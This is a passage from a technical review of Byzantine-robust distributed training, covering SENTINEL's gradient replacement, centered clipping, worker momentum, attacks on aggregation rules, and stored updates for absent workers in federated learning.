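The pseudocode does not fully implement this rule. It adds violations and issues bans before it counts the flags, and clearing the flags reverses neither, so honest workers keep a violation for a shift they did not cause. In the backward pass, the count also includes paths tainted by a later stage, so a few attackers in different stages can trigger the rule without being a majority in any of them.

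### What an average of activation gradients leaves out

Replacing an activation gradient has a drawback that replacing a parameter gradient does not. This argument is based on the chain rule and is not from the SENTINEL paper.

Suppose a layer multiplies its input x by a weight w. The gradient for w is the average of xδ over the examples, where δ is the activation gradient at the layer's output. For two examples with (x, δ) equal to (1, 1) and (−1, −1), both products are 1, so the gradient for w is 1. If a verifier replaces each δ with the average of the two, which is 0, both products become 0 and the weight does not change, although the original gradients from both examples would change it in the same direction.

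In general,

mean of xδ = (mean of x) × (mean of δ) + covariance of x and δ

The covariance measures how x and δ vary together across examples. Replacing δ with a constant keeps the first term but removes the covariance, so the resulting gradient can have the wrong sign. For the (x, δ) pairs (1, 3) and (3, −2), the correct gradient is −1.5, but replacing both δ values with their average of 0.5 gives +1.

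Unlike lag bias, this error remains even if the parameters stay fixed and the averages are up to date, so a smaller learning rate does not reduce it. Averaging parameter gradients would avoid it, because each worker multiplies x by δ before the averaging. In the first example, that average would be 1, the correct value. The error also does not affect parameters that are only added to a layer's output, since their gradient is δ alone.

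Averaging probably removes much of the gradient signal in language models. SENTINEL averages activation gradients entry by entry, so it combines the entries for the 40th word-piece of one text with those for the 40th word-piece of an unrelated text. If such gradients were independent with a mean of zero, averaging over eight workers at β = 0.8 would leave 1/72 of the variance, and the substitute would be about 12% of a real gradient's typical size. Real gradients may have more in common, but the less they share, the closer the substitute is to zero.

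### Zeros instead of momentum

Dolatabadi and colleagues decided against sending zeros for the fixed grid because zeros would effectively stall training on the affected path. They leave the search for a better substitute to future work. Zeros from one path would do less harm than their objection suggests, because they shorten the stage's step by only about an eighth and the other seven paths keep training the stage.

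Dolatabadi and colleagues then used zeros themselves in a more realistic version of the system, built on SWARM, an existing framework for training over the internet. SWARM has no fixed paths. Machines called trainers each take a small batch through all the stages and choose an available worker at every stage. Every activation and activation gradient already passes through a trainer, so the trainers also did the verifiers' job. The test used 32 trainers and 128 workers. Each trainer keeps its own averages for every stage, and the trainers synchronise these only once, at the end of the warm-up. They share violation counts through a distributed table, so a worker's violations with different trainers count towards the same limit.

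The SWARM version tests vectors against the averages in the same way but replaces flagged gradients with zeros. Dolatabadi and colleagues report that this made training more stable, but they give no side-by-side comparison. They argue in a footnote that zeros don't harm convergence in SWARM because random routing sends the next batch through different workers, so no group of workers keeps receiving zeros.

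The lost covariance may explain why zeros might even be better. At each step, a trainer in SWARM adds only one vector per stage to its average, while a verifier in the grid adds up to eight. Under the same assumption of independent gradients, the trainer's average is about a third of a real gradient's typical size, compared with 12% in the grid. Most of that average would be noise from other texts, which a worker would multiply by the activations of the current batch. Using zeros would avoid adding this noise, though they contribute nothing useful.

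The version of SENTINEL closest to real use therefore still uses momentum to detect suspect gradients but no longer uses it to replace them. This is some evidence against substituting stale momentum on pipeline links, although a single unquantified observation is not conclusive.

### Verifiers and Pluralis's public training runs

SENTINEL comes from Pluralis Research, which also organises public runs where volunteers train language models together. Pluralis's systems have moved away from the design SENTINEL requires.

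The first of these runs, Node-0, trained a model with 7.5 billion parameters in 2025. Snewin explains in *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack* that its protection against malicious workers was a weak check that they were running the right code. His example of a malicious worker is one that sends random gradients because they take less computation to produce than correct ones. He says stage-level verification could be added later.

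The next run, in May 2026, still suited SENTINEL. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes how 330 contributor machines trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model over 40 days. Trainers relayed every activation and activation gradient between the stages, and Pluralis ran the first and last stages itself, which closely matches SENTINEL's assumptions. To keep out malicious participants, a gatekeeper service verified each joining machine's software package. Workers also shut themselves down if they found invalid values in their gradients, but this check runs on the contributor's own machine, so it guards against faults, not against someone who has changed the software.

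That run also combined the copies of a stage differently from SENTINEL's grid. In the grid, the copies average their gradients, which immediately dilutes one stale gradient in eight. The workers that Avraham and colleagues describe take their own optimiser steps without exchanging parameter gradients, and average 5% of their weights every 20 steps. A substituted gradient would therefore enter one worker's update directly, diluted at first only by the other batches that worker processed in the same step. It would affect the rest of the stage later, through the averaged weights.

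The September 2026 run, with a 13-billion-parameter model, removed the trainers. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* page lists direct routing between workers as one of the two changes that this run tested. In the system described on Pluralis' *Training Architecture* page, each worker chooses a worker in the next stage and sends its activations directly to it, and the activation gradients return by the same route. The only central service, the Metadata Store, records which workers are present and how far training has progressed, but no batch passes through it. This design therefore has no trusted machine that receives the vectors SENTINEL would test and could run its verifiers.

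Restoring them would mean sending each vector, or a copy of it, through a trusted machine, which would add traffic on slow home connections. The receiving worker could run the test instead, but it may be malicious too, and it would see only the vectors sent to it. Pluralis removes contributors that repeatedly fail in the rounds where workers average their weights, but a worker can complete every round and still send false activations. Pluralis' *Agora* overview warns that a long run will eventually attract people who join to disrupt it.

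## Centered clipping: moving a suspect gradient most of the way to the old average

SENTINEL forwards an activation gradient unchanged if it falls within the accepted range and replaces all of it otherwise, even if it is only just outside. Centered clipping, which Karimireddy and colleagues proposed in 2021 for data parallelism, replaces only part of a suspect vector.

### The clipping rule

The server stores a reference vector v, by default the combined vector from the previous step. It measures how far each worker's vector x is from v and leaves x alone if the distance is at most a limit τ. If x is farther away, the server uses the point at distance τ from v in the direction of x:

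clipped x = v + τ (x − v)/‖x − v‖

The double bars stand for the length of a vector. The server then averages all n vectors and uses the result as both the update and the next reference.

Suppose v = (1, 2), seven honest workers all send (1.5, 2), and an eighth worker sends (7, 10). The eighth vector differs from the reference by (6, 8), which has length 10. With τ = 2, the server keeps a fifth of that difference and uses (1, 2) + (1.2, 1.6) = (2.2, 3.6). The suspect vector has moved 80% of the way back to the old average. Other values of τ give these results:

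| Limit τ | Eighth vector after clipping | Average of all eight | Distance from the honest average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 2) | (1, 2) | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | (1.3, 2.4) | (1.48, 2.05) | 0.06 |
| 2 | (2.2, 3.6) | (1.59, 2.20) | 0.22 |
| 10 or more | (7, 10) | (2.19, 3.00) | 1.21 |

At τ = 0 the server replaces the suspect vector with the old average, which is full gradient replacement. But the same limit applies to the honest workers, so the server discards their vectors too and the result stays at (1, 2). At τ = 10 the server changes nothing, so the rule is plain averaging. The best limit in this example is close to the honest workers' distance from the reference, which the server doesn't know in advance.

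A malicious worker can still choose the direction of its contribution, but it can move the average by at most τ/n compared with sending v itself, or 0.25 for τ = 2 and eight workers. The server may repeat the clipping within a step, using the latest average as the reference, but each pass then lets the worker move the average by up to another τ/n. The reference also drifts over many steps, up to the worked example's limit of γτ/(1 − γ) if the honest vectors stay within τ.

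Partial replacement handles abrupt changes better than full replacement. If the data change and every honest vector is suddenly far from the old average, full replacement discards all of the honest vectors, which is why SENTINEL needs a separate majority rule. Centered clipping lets the average move towards the new value by up to τ per step. If the honest gradient jumps by 20 and τ = 2, the average catches up in ten steps with eight honest workers, or about 13 if one attacker pushes in the opposite direction.

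The rule is also cheap. It needs one distance per worker, so 25 for 25 workers, whereas Krum compares every pair, which makes 300.

### Small pushes that add up

A limit on each step does not stop an attack that spreads its effect over many steps. Suppose 25 workers send gradients with a noise standard deviation of 1, and five of them add 0.3 to theirs every time. This moves the average by 0.06, which checking one step at a time cannot reliably detect because the average's own noise has a standard deviation of 0.2. After 1,000 steps the shifts add up to 60, while the noise, which partly cancels, adds up to about 6.

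The impossibility result from the worked example covers every algorithm whose output would stay the same if somebody shuffled the vectors among the workers in each round. For any such algorithm, Karimireddy and colleagues find a loss on which the permanent error, measured as expected excess loss, is at least proportional to

δσ²/μ

where δ is the malicious share of the workers, σ² is the noise variance and μ is the loss's minimum curvature. The error is therefore larger for flatter losses.

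The proof requires at least 4(1 + log t) malicious workers for a run of t steps, where log is taken as the natural logarithm. A run of 10,000 steps therefore needs at least 41 malicious workers, or 328 workers in total if one in eight is malicious. The theorem does not formally cover a system of eight workers or the paper's own experiments with 25.

This result still applies to centered clipping, even though its old average is a kind of memory. The average combines all the workers' vectors, so shuffling the vectors among workers would not change it. A defence against steady pushes has to keep some record of each worker separately. In the 25-worker experiments, centered clipping, like the other rules, lost significant accuracy under a steady small push when the workers sent plain gradients. The shared average that SENTINEL uses for gradient replacement has the same weakness.

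### Why the workers send their own momentum

The simplest such memory is the worker momentum from the worked example, where each worker sends the server an average of its own gradients instead of its latest gradient.

With a plain average, the result is the same whether the workers or the server compute the momentum, because averaging over workers and averaging over time can happen in either order. The order does matter for medians, Krum and clipping. Momentum at the workers removes most of the noise from the vectors before the aggregation rule is applied, whereas momentum at the server only smooths the rule's output.

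El-Mhamdi and colleagues analyse the effect through the ratio of the noise variance to the squared length of the true gradient. Many robust rules work reliably only when this ratio is small. Suppose the true gradient stays constant with length λ. In the plain decayed sum they use, the squared signal grows to λ²/(1 − β)² and the noise variance to σ²/(1 − β²). Dividing one by the other gives

noise-to-signal ratio = (1 − β)/(1 + β) × σ²/λ²

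At β = 0.9, the variance grows about fivefold and the squared signal grows a hundredfold, so the ratio of variance to squared signal falls to one nineteenth of its original value. The averaged form of momentum scales both down equally, so it gives the same ratio.

The benefit depends on the gradient keeping roughly the same direction. If it reversed at every step, successive gradients would nearly cancel in the momentum, and at β = 0.9 the ratio would become 19 times worse. Real training falls between these extremes. El-Mhamdi and colleagues found that successive gradients reinforced one another for roughly the first dozen steps, after which their measure of agreement fluctuated between positive and negative. They recommend a high β and a low learning rate, as far as ordinary training allows.

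That work was published as *Distributed Momentum for Byzantine-Resilient Stochastic Gradient Descent* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2021), which covers 736 training configurations with two attacks and six defences, each run five times. Wherever an attack had cut the best accuracy by at least 20%, worker momentum raised it again, recovering at least 20% in more than 60% of those cases and less in the rest. These results support adding worker momentum to many different rules.

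### What the convergence guarantee covers

Karimireddy and colleagues combine worker momentum with a robust rule and prove that training then converges. They assume that the loss is smooth and bounded below, that every honest worker draws from the same data, and that the gradient noise is independent between workers with variance at most σ². The malicious workers may know everything the honest ones compute, but they must be the same workers throughout. After T steps, ignoring constants, the average squared length of the gradient is at most about

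σ √((1/n + δ)/T)

This bound shrinks to zero as T grows, whereas the error in the impossibility result does not. The bound takes 1 + δn times as many steps to reach a given value as it would without attackers, where δn is the number of attackers. One attacker among eight doubles the number of steps, and five among 25 multiply it by six. Adding workers does not shorten the run much if the malicious share stays the same, because δ soon exceeds 1/n.

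Centered clipping itself has far less favourable constants. The proof requires at most 10% of the workers to be malicious, so it does not cover one attacker among eight workers. Let δ be the fraction of workers that are malicious, and ρ² the largest expected squared distance between two honest vectors. After enough clipping passes, the squared error of the combined vector is at most about 4,000δρ². With one attacker among 25 workers, this bound is 160ρ², while no rule can guarantee less than 0.04ρ². Karimireddy and colleagues did not try to tighten these constants and expect that both the 4,000 and the 10% could be improved.

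The proof also shows that a single clipping pass is enough if the old average is typically no farther from the honest average than two honest vectors are from each other. Small training steps help keep it that close, which makes the old average a good starting point.

In practice the rule did much better than the constants suggest. Karimireddy and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 25 workers. Five workers were malicious in three of the four attacks, and 11 were in the other. With worker momentum, centered clipping had the best accuracy in almost every test. Against the two strongest attacks then known, its accuracy came very close to that of training without attackers. Without momentum, varying τ from 0.1 to 1,000 made little difference to the final accuracy, which suggested that the limit hardly needed tuning.

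### Attackers that aim at the old average

Centered clipping had an advantage against those two attacks because both add an error to the current honest average. Part of the distance between such a vector and the old average is therefore the change in the honest average, and clipping shrinks that change and the error together. Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantines can also Learn from History*, tested attackers that build their vectors around the old average instead. Clipping barely changes these vectors, so most of the error remains.

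They trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with 25 workers that all drew from the same data. The table gives the final accuracy in per cent for centered clipping with τ = 1 and worker momentum β = 0.99. Random guessing would score 10%.

| Malicious workers | Error hidden in the honest noise | Reversed honest gradient | Aimed at the old average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.7 | 86.4 | 85.1 |
| 2 | 86.8 | 86.8 | 79.6 |
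| 3 | 85.9 | 85.3 | 65.9 |
| 5 | 84.6 | 85.8 | 48.9 |
| 7 | 80.0 | 84.9 | 45.8 |
| 12 | 40.0 | 82.4 | 25.0 |

With five attackers, accuracy is about 36 percentage points lower than under the older attacks. On CIFAR-100, it is 19%, compared with about 60%.

These results do not contradict the convergence guarantee. Five attackers among 25 are 20% of the workers, twice what the proof for centered clipping allows. Within that limit, accuracy fell by about 1 point with one attacker and 7 with two. The guarantee also covers only the size of the gradient in a long run, not accuracy.

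Worker momentum still helped a great deal. With one attacker and no momentum, the new attack cut accuracy to 60%, while the older attacks left it at 86% or more. With β = 0.99, the same attacker had little effect on accuracy. With five attackers, momentum raised accuracy from 23% to 49%, which is still too low for a successful defence.

The attack also worked against rules that don't use an old reference. One such rule is the trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest values of each parameter's gradient. With five attackers and β = 0.99, training with it reached 66% accuracy under this attack, compared with 83% under the attack hidden in noise. Much of the damage therefore probably comes from pushing consistently in one direction. To check this, Özfatura and colleagues made the error in the attack hidden in noise change sign at every step, and training with the trimmed mean then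 converged normally.

One of their measurements is a problem for any defence that trusts similarity to an old average. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors with the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. With τ = 1 and β = 0.99, the honest average had a similarity of only 0.04 to the old average, compared with 0.27 for the malicious vectors, so the attackers looked more normal than the honest workers by this measure. The old average had already absorbed part of the attack, so the comparison would be less extreme in a clean run.

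The choice of limit matters more than the first experiments suggested. With five attackers, lowering τ to 0.1 raised accuracy under the new attack from 49% to 65%, but reduced it to 80% and 75% under the older attacks. When the workers had different mixes of image classes, training with τ = 0.1 and momentum failed to converge on CIFAR-10 even without attackers. Özfatura and colleagues also found that training was more likely to diverge with τ at 10 or above.

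Özfatura and colleagues assume that attackers know the honest gradients, but in their tests the attack also worked when it used only the old average, which every worker learns from the server. To counter it, they make the reference harder to predict. The server sorts the workers by how similar their vectors are to the old average, then forms small groups that each mix more and less similar vectors. It clips the average of one group at a time, and each result becomes the reference for the next group. With 25 workers in groups of three, the server goes through nine groups per step.

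At β = 0.9 this restored accuracy to near the level without attackers. The tests used the same five attacks as before, none designed against the new rule. The rule may have the same problem as centered clipping, which also looked strong until somebody attacked its reference directly.

Gradient replacement makes it even harder to keep the reference secret, because the substitute sent to a worker is the reference itself. In SENTINEL's grid, a verifier keeps its average private until it flags a vector, then sends that average to the worker at the previous stage. If that worker is also malicious, it learns the exact average that the verifier compares with new vectors.

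### Workers that are malicious only some of the time

One weakness of worker momentum is that a worker's average includes its earlier gradients, so a malicious worker that becomes honest keeps sending part of its old false signal. After k honest steps, a fraction βᵏ of that signal remains. Recovery takes roughly 1/(1 − β) steps (ten at β = 0.9, 100 at β = 0.99), after which a little over a third of the signal is left.

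*Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (Dorfman, Yehya and Levy, 2024) gives an example in which three workers take turns being malicious, so two are honest at any moment. Each worker's next turn starts before its momentum has recovered from the last one. From the second cycle on, every worker's momentum contains at least 48% of the false signal at every step. No rule for combining the three momentum vectors can recover the honest average, because all of them are contaminated. The attacker can make the false signal, and therefore the resulting error, as large as it likes.

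A simulation with two parameters and 3,000 steps confirmed this. When the workers took turns being malicious, the error stopped falling early and settled at a level that rose with the attack's strength. When the same worker was malicious throughout, the final error did not rise with the attack's strength.

Larger tests support the recovery-time estimate. Dorfman and colleagues trained a handwritten-digit classifier with 17 workers, eight of them malicious, and drew a new set of malicious workers at regular intervals. With β = 0.99, training failed when the set changed every 100 steps, which is exactly the recovery time. With β = 0.9, training still worked well when the set changed every 20 steps.

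A long average therefore protects better against attackers that stay the same, and a short one against attackers that change. Both kinds are plausible in a run with volunteers' machines. Dorfman and colleagues give examples of unintended switching, such as intermittent hardware faults and software updates that introduce or remove a vulnerability. A worker could clear its average after recovering, but only if it detected that something had been wrong.

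### Replacing memory with larger batches

Their remedy, DynaBRO, avoids carrying gradients over from one round to the next. It reduces the noise by occasionally using much larger batches within a round. In each round the server draws a random level J, which is 1 with probability ½, 2 with probability ¼, 3 with probability ⅛ and so on. Every worker computes 2ᴶ gradients at the same parameters. The server applies its robust rule three times: to single gradients, to averages over half of them, and to averages over all of them. If g₀, gⱼ₋₁ and gⱼ are the results, the update is

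g₀ + 2ᴶ (gⱼ − gⱼ₋₁)

with j equal to the level drawn. The factor 2ᴶ makes up for how rarely the server draws a high level. On average each level contributes its difference exactly once, so (g₁ − g₀), (g₂ − g₁) and the rest cancel in sequence and leave the result for the largest batches. At that level honest workers barely differ, and an attacker has little noise to hide in.

Workers could still turn malicious halfway through a round, so the server compares gⱼ with gⱼ₋₁ and uses only g₀ if they differ by more than the noise in honest workers' gradients could cause. With this check, Dorfman and colleagues prove nearly the same convergence rate as for fixed attackers, provided that such changes within a round affect at most about √T of the T rounds, or on the order of 100 rounds in 10,000. Changes between rounds do no extra harm, because the server uses no gradients from earlier rounds.

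For 10,000 rounds, the paper's bound gives a modest average of about 20 gradient computations per worker per round, but the highest level requires 8,192 in a single round. Such a round should occur about once in the run. In a pipeline of volunteers' computers, a round that takes thousands of times as long as usual would be a serious practical problem.

In the digit experiments, accuracy stayed stable no matter how often the set of malicious workers changed. Every method used the same total number of gradient computations. On CIFAR-10, momentum at β = 0.9 did slightly better when few workers were malicious at a time, but the new method did clearly better when more were malicious and they sometimes formed a majority. These experiments left out the safeguard, so they do not test the complete method.

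### Heavy-tailed noise and newer uses of history

DynaBRO's proof assumes that the noise in a gradient never exceeds a fixed limit. Karimireddy and colleagues had earlier criticised this assumption because it excludes even bell-shaped noise, which can take any value. Dorfman and colleagues note that DynaBRO's analysis could extend to noise whose large values are about as rare as in a bell curve. Heavy-tailed noise, in which very large values are much more common, would still be excluded. The guarantee for worker momentum requires only a finite variance, so it covers some heavy-tailed noise, but unlike DynaBRO's proof, it does not allow the attackers to change.

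Heavy-tailed noise is most likely in the setting that matters for SENTINEL. Karimireddy and colleagues associate it with language tasks and unbalanced data, and describe the noise as nearly bell-shaped in standard image tasks with large batches. The larger experiments on clipping and on switching attackers all used image classifiers, so it is unclear how far their accuracy figures apply to language models.

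Clipping with a fixed limit can introduce an error even without an attacker. In an example from Karimireddy and colleagues, honest gradients are single numbers of at least 1 with probability density 3/x⁴. Their mean is 1.5, but a few are very large. If the server has many honest workers and clips at τ = 1, the reference settles at about 1.41, where the clipped differences average to zero. Adding more workers would not help. A larger τ reduces the error but lets attackers move the reference further. Worker momentum also reduces the error because it averages out rare large gradients before the server clips them.

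Defences from 2025 and 2026 use history in different ways. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* relies on worker momentum. SENTINEL keeps only a violation count for each worker, and that count doesn't protect against steady pushes too small to fail the test. Keeping so little history also means that a worker that becomes honest again sends a fresh gradient immediately.

Recovery takes longer with the separate averages that Otsuka and colleagues keep for absent workers, because a false signal fades only in rounds when the worker takes part. If a worker takes part in one round out of ten, a recovery time of ten rounds at β = 0.9 becomes about 100 rounds.

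## Stored updates for workers that are absent

Otsuka and colleagues store averages for absent workers, building on an older method from federated learning, in which phones, hospitals or other participants train a shared model without handing over their data. When a participant drops out because a battery runs low or a connection fails, the server needs a substitute for its update. The earlier work assumes no attackers, so any harm to training comes from the stale substitutes.

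### Reusing each device's last update

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Federated Learning in the Presence of Arbitrary Device Unavailability*, proposed an algorithm called MIFA (memory-augmented impatient federated averaging). The server keeps a table with one entry per device, and each round works as follows:

1. The server sends the current parameters to every available device.
2. Each of these devices takes K steps of SGD on its own data and returns the sum of its K gradients.
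3. The server overwrites those devices' entries and leaves the entries of absent devices as they were.
4. The server averages all n entries, old and new, and moves the parameters against that average.

The alternative is to average updates from only the devices present, which weights each device's data by its attendance. If half the devices are present in 90% of rounds and the other half in 10%, the second half gets only about 10% of the weight, and training minimises a loss that hardly reflects its data. Filling the gaps with a shared average doesn't correct this, because that average is skewed by attendance in the same way.

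MIFA gives every device a weight of 1/n, whether or not it is present. As training settles and absent devices return, the stored updates all come from nearly the same parameters, so their mean approaches the gradient of the full loss. This is why storing the eighth worker's own gradient kept training close to the joint optimum in the worked example.

### How the length of absences affects convergence

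For losses with a minimum curvature μ, Gu and colleagues prove that the expected excess loss after T rounds is at most about

(1 + τ̄)σ²/(μnKT) + A τₘₐₓ²/(μ²T²)

leaving out constant factors and some further terms that shrink like 1/T². Here τ̄ is the average number of rounds since a device last took part, τₘₐₓ is the largest such number, and A depends on the noise, the smoothness of the loss and how much the devices' data differ.

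The first term reflects lost data. If each device is available at random in 10% of rounds, τ̄ is about 9, so the run needs ten times as many rounds as it would if every device were always available. But each device computes a tenth as many gradients per round, so the total computation stays the same. Gu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this dependence by more than a constant factor.

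The second term comes from the staleness of stored entries. As with lag bias, the error in an entry grows with the distance the parameters have moved since it was stored, which is about τ steps for an entry τ rounds old. The learning rate in the theorem falls as 1/T, so the squared error falls as τ²/T². Doubling the length of the run halves the first term and quarters the second.

The second term can still take a long time to become negligible. With 100 devices, ten local steps, an average absence of nine rounds and a longest absence of 50, the paper's condition gives about 250,000 rounds. Gu and colleagues suspect that the dependence on the longest absence may come from their method of proof.

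The theorem allows absences to lengthen during the run, which the paper calls a very mild assumption. But beyond a fixed allowance, the permitted absence grows by only one round for every 40(L/μ)^1.5 rounds of training. For L/μ = 100, that is one round for every 40,000. Every device must also take part in the first round, since otherwise the table starts with gaps.

Neural networks need a separate theorem, because their losses have no minimum curvature. The main term in its bound shrinks like √((1 + ν̄)/(nKT)), where ν̄ is the average over devices of each device's longest absence. This result requires a fixed limit on every absence and on the size of the gradient noise. Both theorems treat the pattern of absences as given and average over the noise. That assumption fits absences caused by a flat phone battery better than those caused by a security test, because the test flags a gradient partly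 because of its noise.

Another way to avoid favouring devices that are often available is to choose some devices at random and wait until all of them respond. The time this takes depends on the least available device, whereas MIFA's bound depends on the average of 1/p across devices, where p is a device's chance of being available. If 99 devices are available half the time and one is available 1% of the time, the average of 1/p is about 3, while the least available device has a 1/p of 100.

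Gu and colleagues tested these methods on 100 devices that each held images from only two classes. Devices with lower-numbered classes took part less often, so averaging only the devices present favoured the other classes. Training this way improved quickly at first but settled at a visibly worse result on CIFAR-10. Waiting for chosen devices to respond was slow. MIFA had neither problem, even counting the rounds it spent waiting for every device to respond once. It performed about as well as a method that reweights the updates using each device's true availability, which a server would rarely know. Devices were available at random, independently from round to round, so the tests did not cover the long, irregular absences that the theory allows.

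Later comparisons are less favourable to MIFA. *FedSteer* (2026) examines training with extremely stale updates, and MIFA was less accurate than a related method, FedVARP, in all six settings. The gap was between 2.5 and 9 percentage points in five of them, and in the sixth MIFA reached 28.7% and FedVARP 73.1%. FedVARP also stores one update per device, but it assumes that the absent devices' updates have changed by the same average amount as those of the devices present. When ten of 100 devices are present, a change in one of their updates therefore counts ten times as much as it does in MIFA. *FedAdaVR* (2026) argues that MIFA converges slowly because it gives old and new updates equal weight.

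### The cost of a separate memory for each device

For a model with 600 million parameters stored at four bytes each, a shared average takes 2.4 gigabytes, while MIFA's table for 100 devices takes 240 gigabytes.

Gu and colleagues suggest moving this storage to the devices. Each device keeps its last update and sends only the difference between its new update and the old one. The server adds 1/n of that difference to a running average, which gives exactly the same result as the full table. *Overcoming Challenges of Partial Client Participation in Federated Learning* (2025) points out that small devices may not have enough memory for this either. One version of *FedAdaVR* stores the updates at lower numerical precision, and a variant of FedVARP stores one update for each group of devices.

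Moving the storage also creates a security problem, because the server no longer has the individual entries. A malicious device could report the same false difference c every round, adding c/n to the running average each time, so the error would grow without limit. With the full table, the device can only overwrite its own entry. Robust rules such as the median also need the separate entries, so the server has to store the whole table if some devices may be malicious.

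### Reusing gradients that have hardly changed

MIFA reuses old updates because it has no choice. Chen, Giannakis and colleagues (2018), in *LAG*, reuse them deliberately to save communication. In their method, lazily aggregated gradients, each worker compares its new gradient with the last one it uploaded. It uploads nothing if

‖new gradient − last uploaded gradient‖² ≤ (1/(η²n²)) × Σ ξ_d × (length of the step taken d steps ago)²

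where the sum covers the last D steps and the weights ξ_d are constants. The experiments with this rule used D = 10 and weights of 1/10. Each step is η times the combined gradient, so the condition means that the worker's gradient has changed by at most 1/n of the typical length of recent combined gradients. Here the combined gradient is the sum over all workers, not the mean.

Suppose nine workers have recently produced combined gradients of length 18. A worker can skip its upload if its gradient has changed by no more than 2. If three workers skip, their errors add up to at most 6, a third of the combined gradient. By the paper's bound, the step keeps at least 8/9 of its guaranteed progress with only six of the nine uploads.

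In a second version, the server decides which workers to ask based on how far the parameters have moved and how quickly each worker's gradient can change. This also saves the workers computation, but it is more cautious. The table gives the number of uploads that nine workers needed to reach the same very small error on real datasets.

| Method | Linear regression | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
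| Every worker uploads at every step | 5,283 | 33,309 |
| The server decides | 1,756 | 14,423 |
| Each worker decides | 412 | 584 |

Chen and colleagues also prove that LAG converges at the same rate as ordinary gradient descent, up to constants. This is strong evidence that stale gradients can be harmless, but it doesn't carry over to gradient replacement, because the two methods use old gradients under opposite conditions. LAG uses an old gradient only if the new one is close to it, which keeps the error below a limit. A defence replaces only gradients that are further than its threshold τ from the reference, so whenever it replaces an honest gradient, the substitute is wrong by more than τ.

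LAG also depends on exact gradients. *LASG* (Chen, Sun and Yin, 2020) reports that LAG performs poorly with SGD and proposes new conditions for that case. The poor performance is probably because two batches give different gradients even at the same parameters, so the measured change in the gradient stays large as training settles, while the permitted change shrinks as the steps get smaller.

### When most of the sampled workers are malicious

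Absences become more dangerous when some workers are malicious. Suppose five of 20 workers are malicious and the server picks four at random in each round. At least three of the four are malicious in about 3% of rounds, so a run of 100 rounds has a 96% chance of including at least one such round. Robust rules such as the median and Krum offer no protection in such a round, so without a limit on the vectors, it can undo the progress of the whole run.

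Malinovsky, Richtárik and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once*, limit the damage by clipping changes in the gradient. The server keeps an estimate of the gradient from one round to the next. In most rounds, each sampled worker computes a gradient on the same batch at both the new and the previous parameters, and the difference between the two is its message. The message is clipped to the length

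λ = 2L × (distance the parameters just moved)

The server then combines the messages with a robust rule and adds the result to its last estimate.

Smoothness means that an honest worker's gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved, so clipping leaves this difference unchanged unless the workers also compress their messages. Clipping limits the length of a malicious message to λ, so even if every sampled worker is malicious, the estimate moves by at most λ times a constant that depends on the robust rule. The limit λ shrinks as the steps get shorter, whereas centered clipping uses a fixed limit.

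A false change stays in the estimate after the bad round ends. To remove it, the server occasionally asks a larger group of workers for gradients over all their data and builds a new estimate. The group must be large enough to guarantee an honest majority, which means at least 11 of the 20 workers in the example. If the server does this in each round with probability p, a false change lasts about 1/p rounds on average.

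Malinovsky and colleagues prove that the expected squared length of the gradient, at a randomly chosen step, falls like 1/T when all honest workers have the same data. If their data differ, a permanent error remains. Its bound is proportional to ζ²/p, where ζ² is an upper bound on the average squared distance between honest workers' gradients and the overall gradient.

The proof holds only for very small learning rates. With 20 workers, four sampled, and a full-gradient round one time in five, the learning rate can be at most about 1/(100L), even with favourable values for the remaining constants. Gradient descent with exact gradients can use 1/L.

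To test the method, Malinovsky and colleagues trained a simple classification model with 15 honest and five malicious workers, sampling 20% of them in each round. They designed an attack in which the malicious workers behave honestly until they form a majority of those sampled, then send vectors that pull the model back to its starting point. Training stayed near that point without clipping but converged to the exact solution with it, and needed less total computation than using every worker in every round.

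Computing gradients over all the data is impractical for large neural networks, so for these Malinovsky and colleagues clip each worker's momentum around the server's last combined vector instead. They give no proof that this converges. On handwritten digits, none of the robust rules they tried withstood the new attack without clipping. Clipping matched or improved the results under the other attacks.

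### Stored updates under attack

A table with an entry for every worker avoids malicious majorities, provided the robust rule combines all the entries rather than only those of the sampled workers. Otsuka and colleagues take this approach. Their method becomes MIFA if the server uses a plain average, the workers send gradients instead of momentum, and an absent worker's entry stays unchanged.

In their method, the server instead multiplies every stored momentum by 1 − αp in each round, where α is the weight of a new gradient and p is the probability that a worker takes part. This also shrinks the stored momentums of absent workers, which lowers the variance compared with leaving them unchanged.

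The experiments used 25 workers, five of them malicious, with each worker taking part in 10% of rounds. In this setup, malicious workers outnumber honest ones in about 7% of rounds. On CIFAR-10, the methods that combined only the vectors from workers taking part in the current round collapsed within the first pass through the data. Malinovsky and colleagues' clipping method for neural networks remained stable when the workers had similar data, but was less accurate. Stored momentum gave the highest accuracy in most settings, although it did poorly with some robust rules.

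The guarantee for stored momentum also leaves a permanent error when the workers' data differ, but low participation does not amplify this error as the factor of 1/p does in the clipping result. However, the guarantee holds only if the share of malicious workers is below a limit. Suppose the squared error of the robust rule is at most c times that share times the honest vectors' mean squared spread. With c = 10, 10% participation and α = 1, the share must be below one in 540. A smaller α makes the average longer and raises the limit, so α = 0.01 would permit about 18%. The main experiments used centered clipping, for which the proven value of c is about 4,000, so their 20% share of malicious workers is far above what the proof covers.

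In an independent test, the stored entries greatly reduced accuracy. In *SWB-DM*, Saranraj, Saranya and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers on 20 devices and compared the same robust rule with and without a stored entry for every device. The table gives the accuracy in per cent on CIFAR-10 after ten rounds, averaged over the attacks.

| Devices taking part | Malicious devices | Sampled devices only | All stored entries |
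|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | None | 60.6 | 52.2 |
| 50% | 30% | 31.7 | 35.9 |
| 10% | None | 53.4 | 22.6 |
| 10% | 30% | 40.6 | 14.5 |

Stored entries helped only in the second row. Part of the problem is the short run, since at 10% participation about 35% of devices have not taken part after ten rounds. Extending the runs to 25 rounds at this level of participation raised accuracy by 15 points on average, but it was still well below the other method's accuracy after ten rounds. With 500 devices and no attackers, accuracy was 17% after 40 rounds, while plain averaging of the sampled devices reached 30% after ten.

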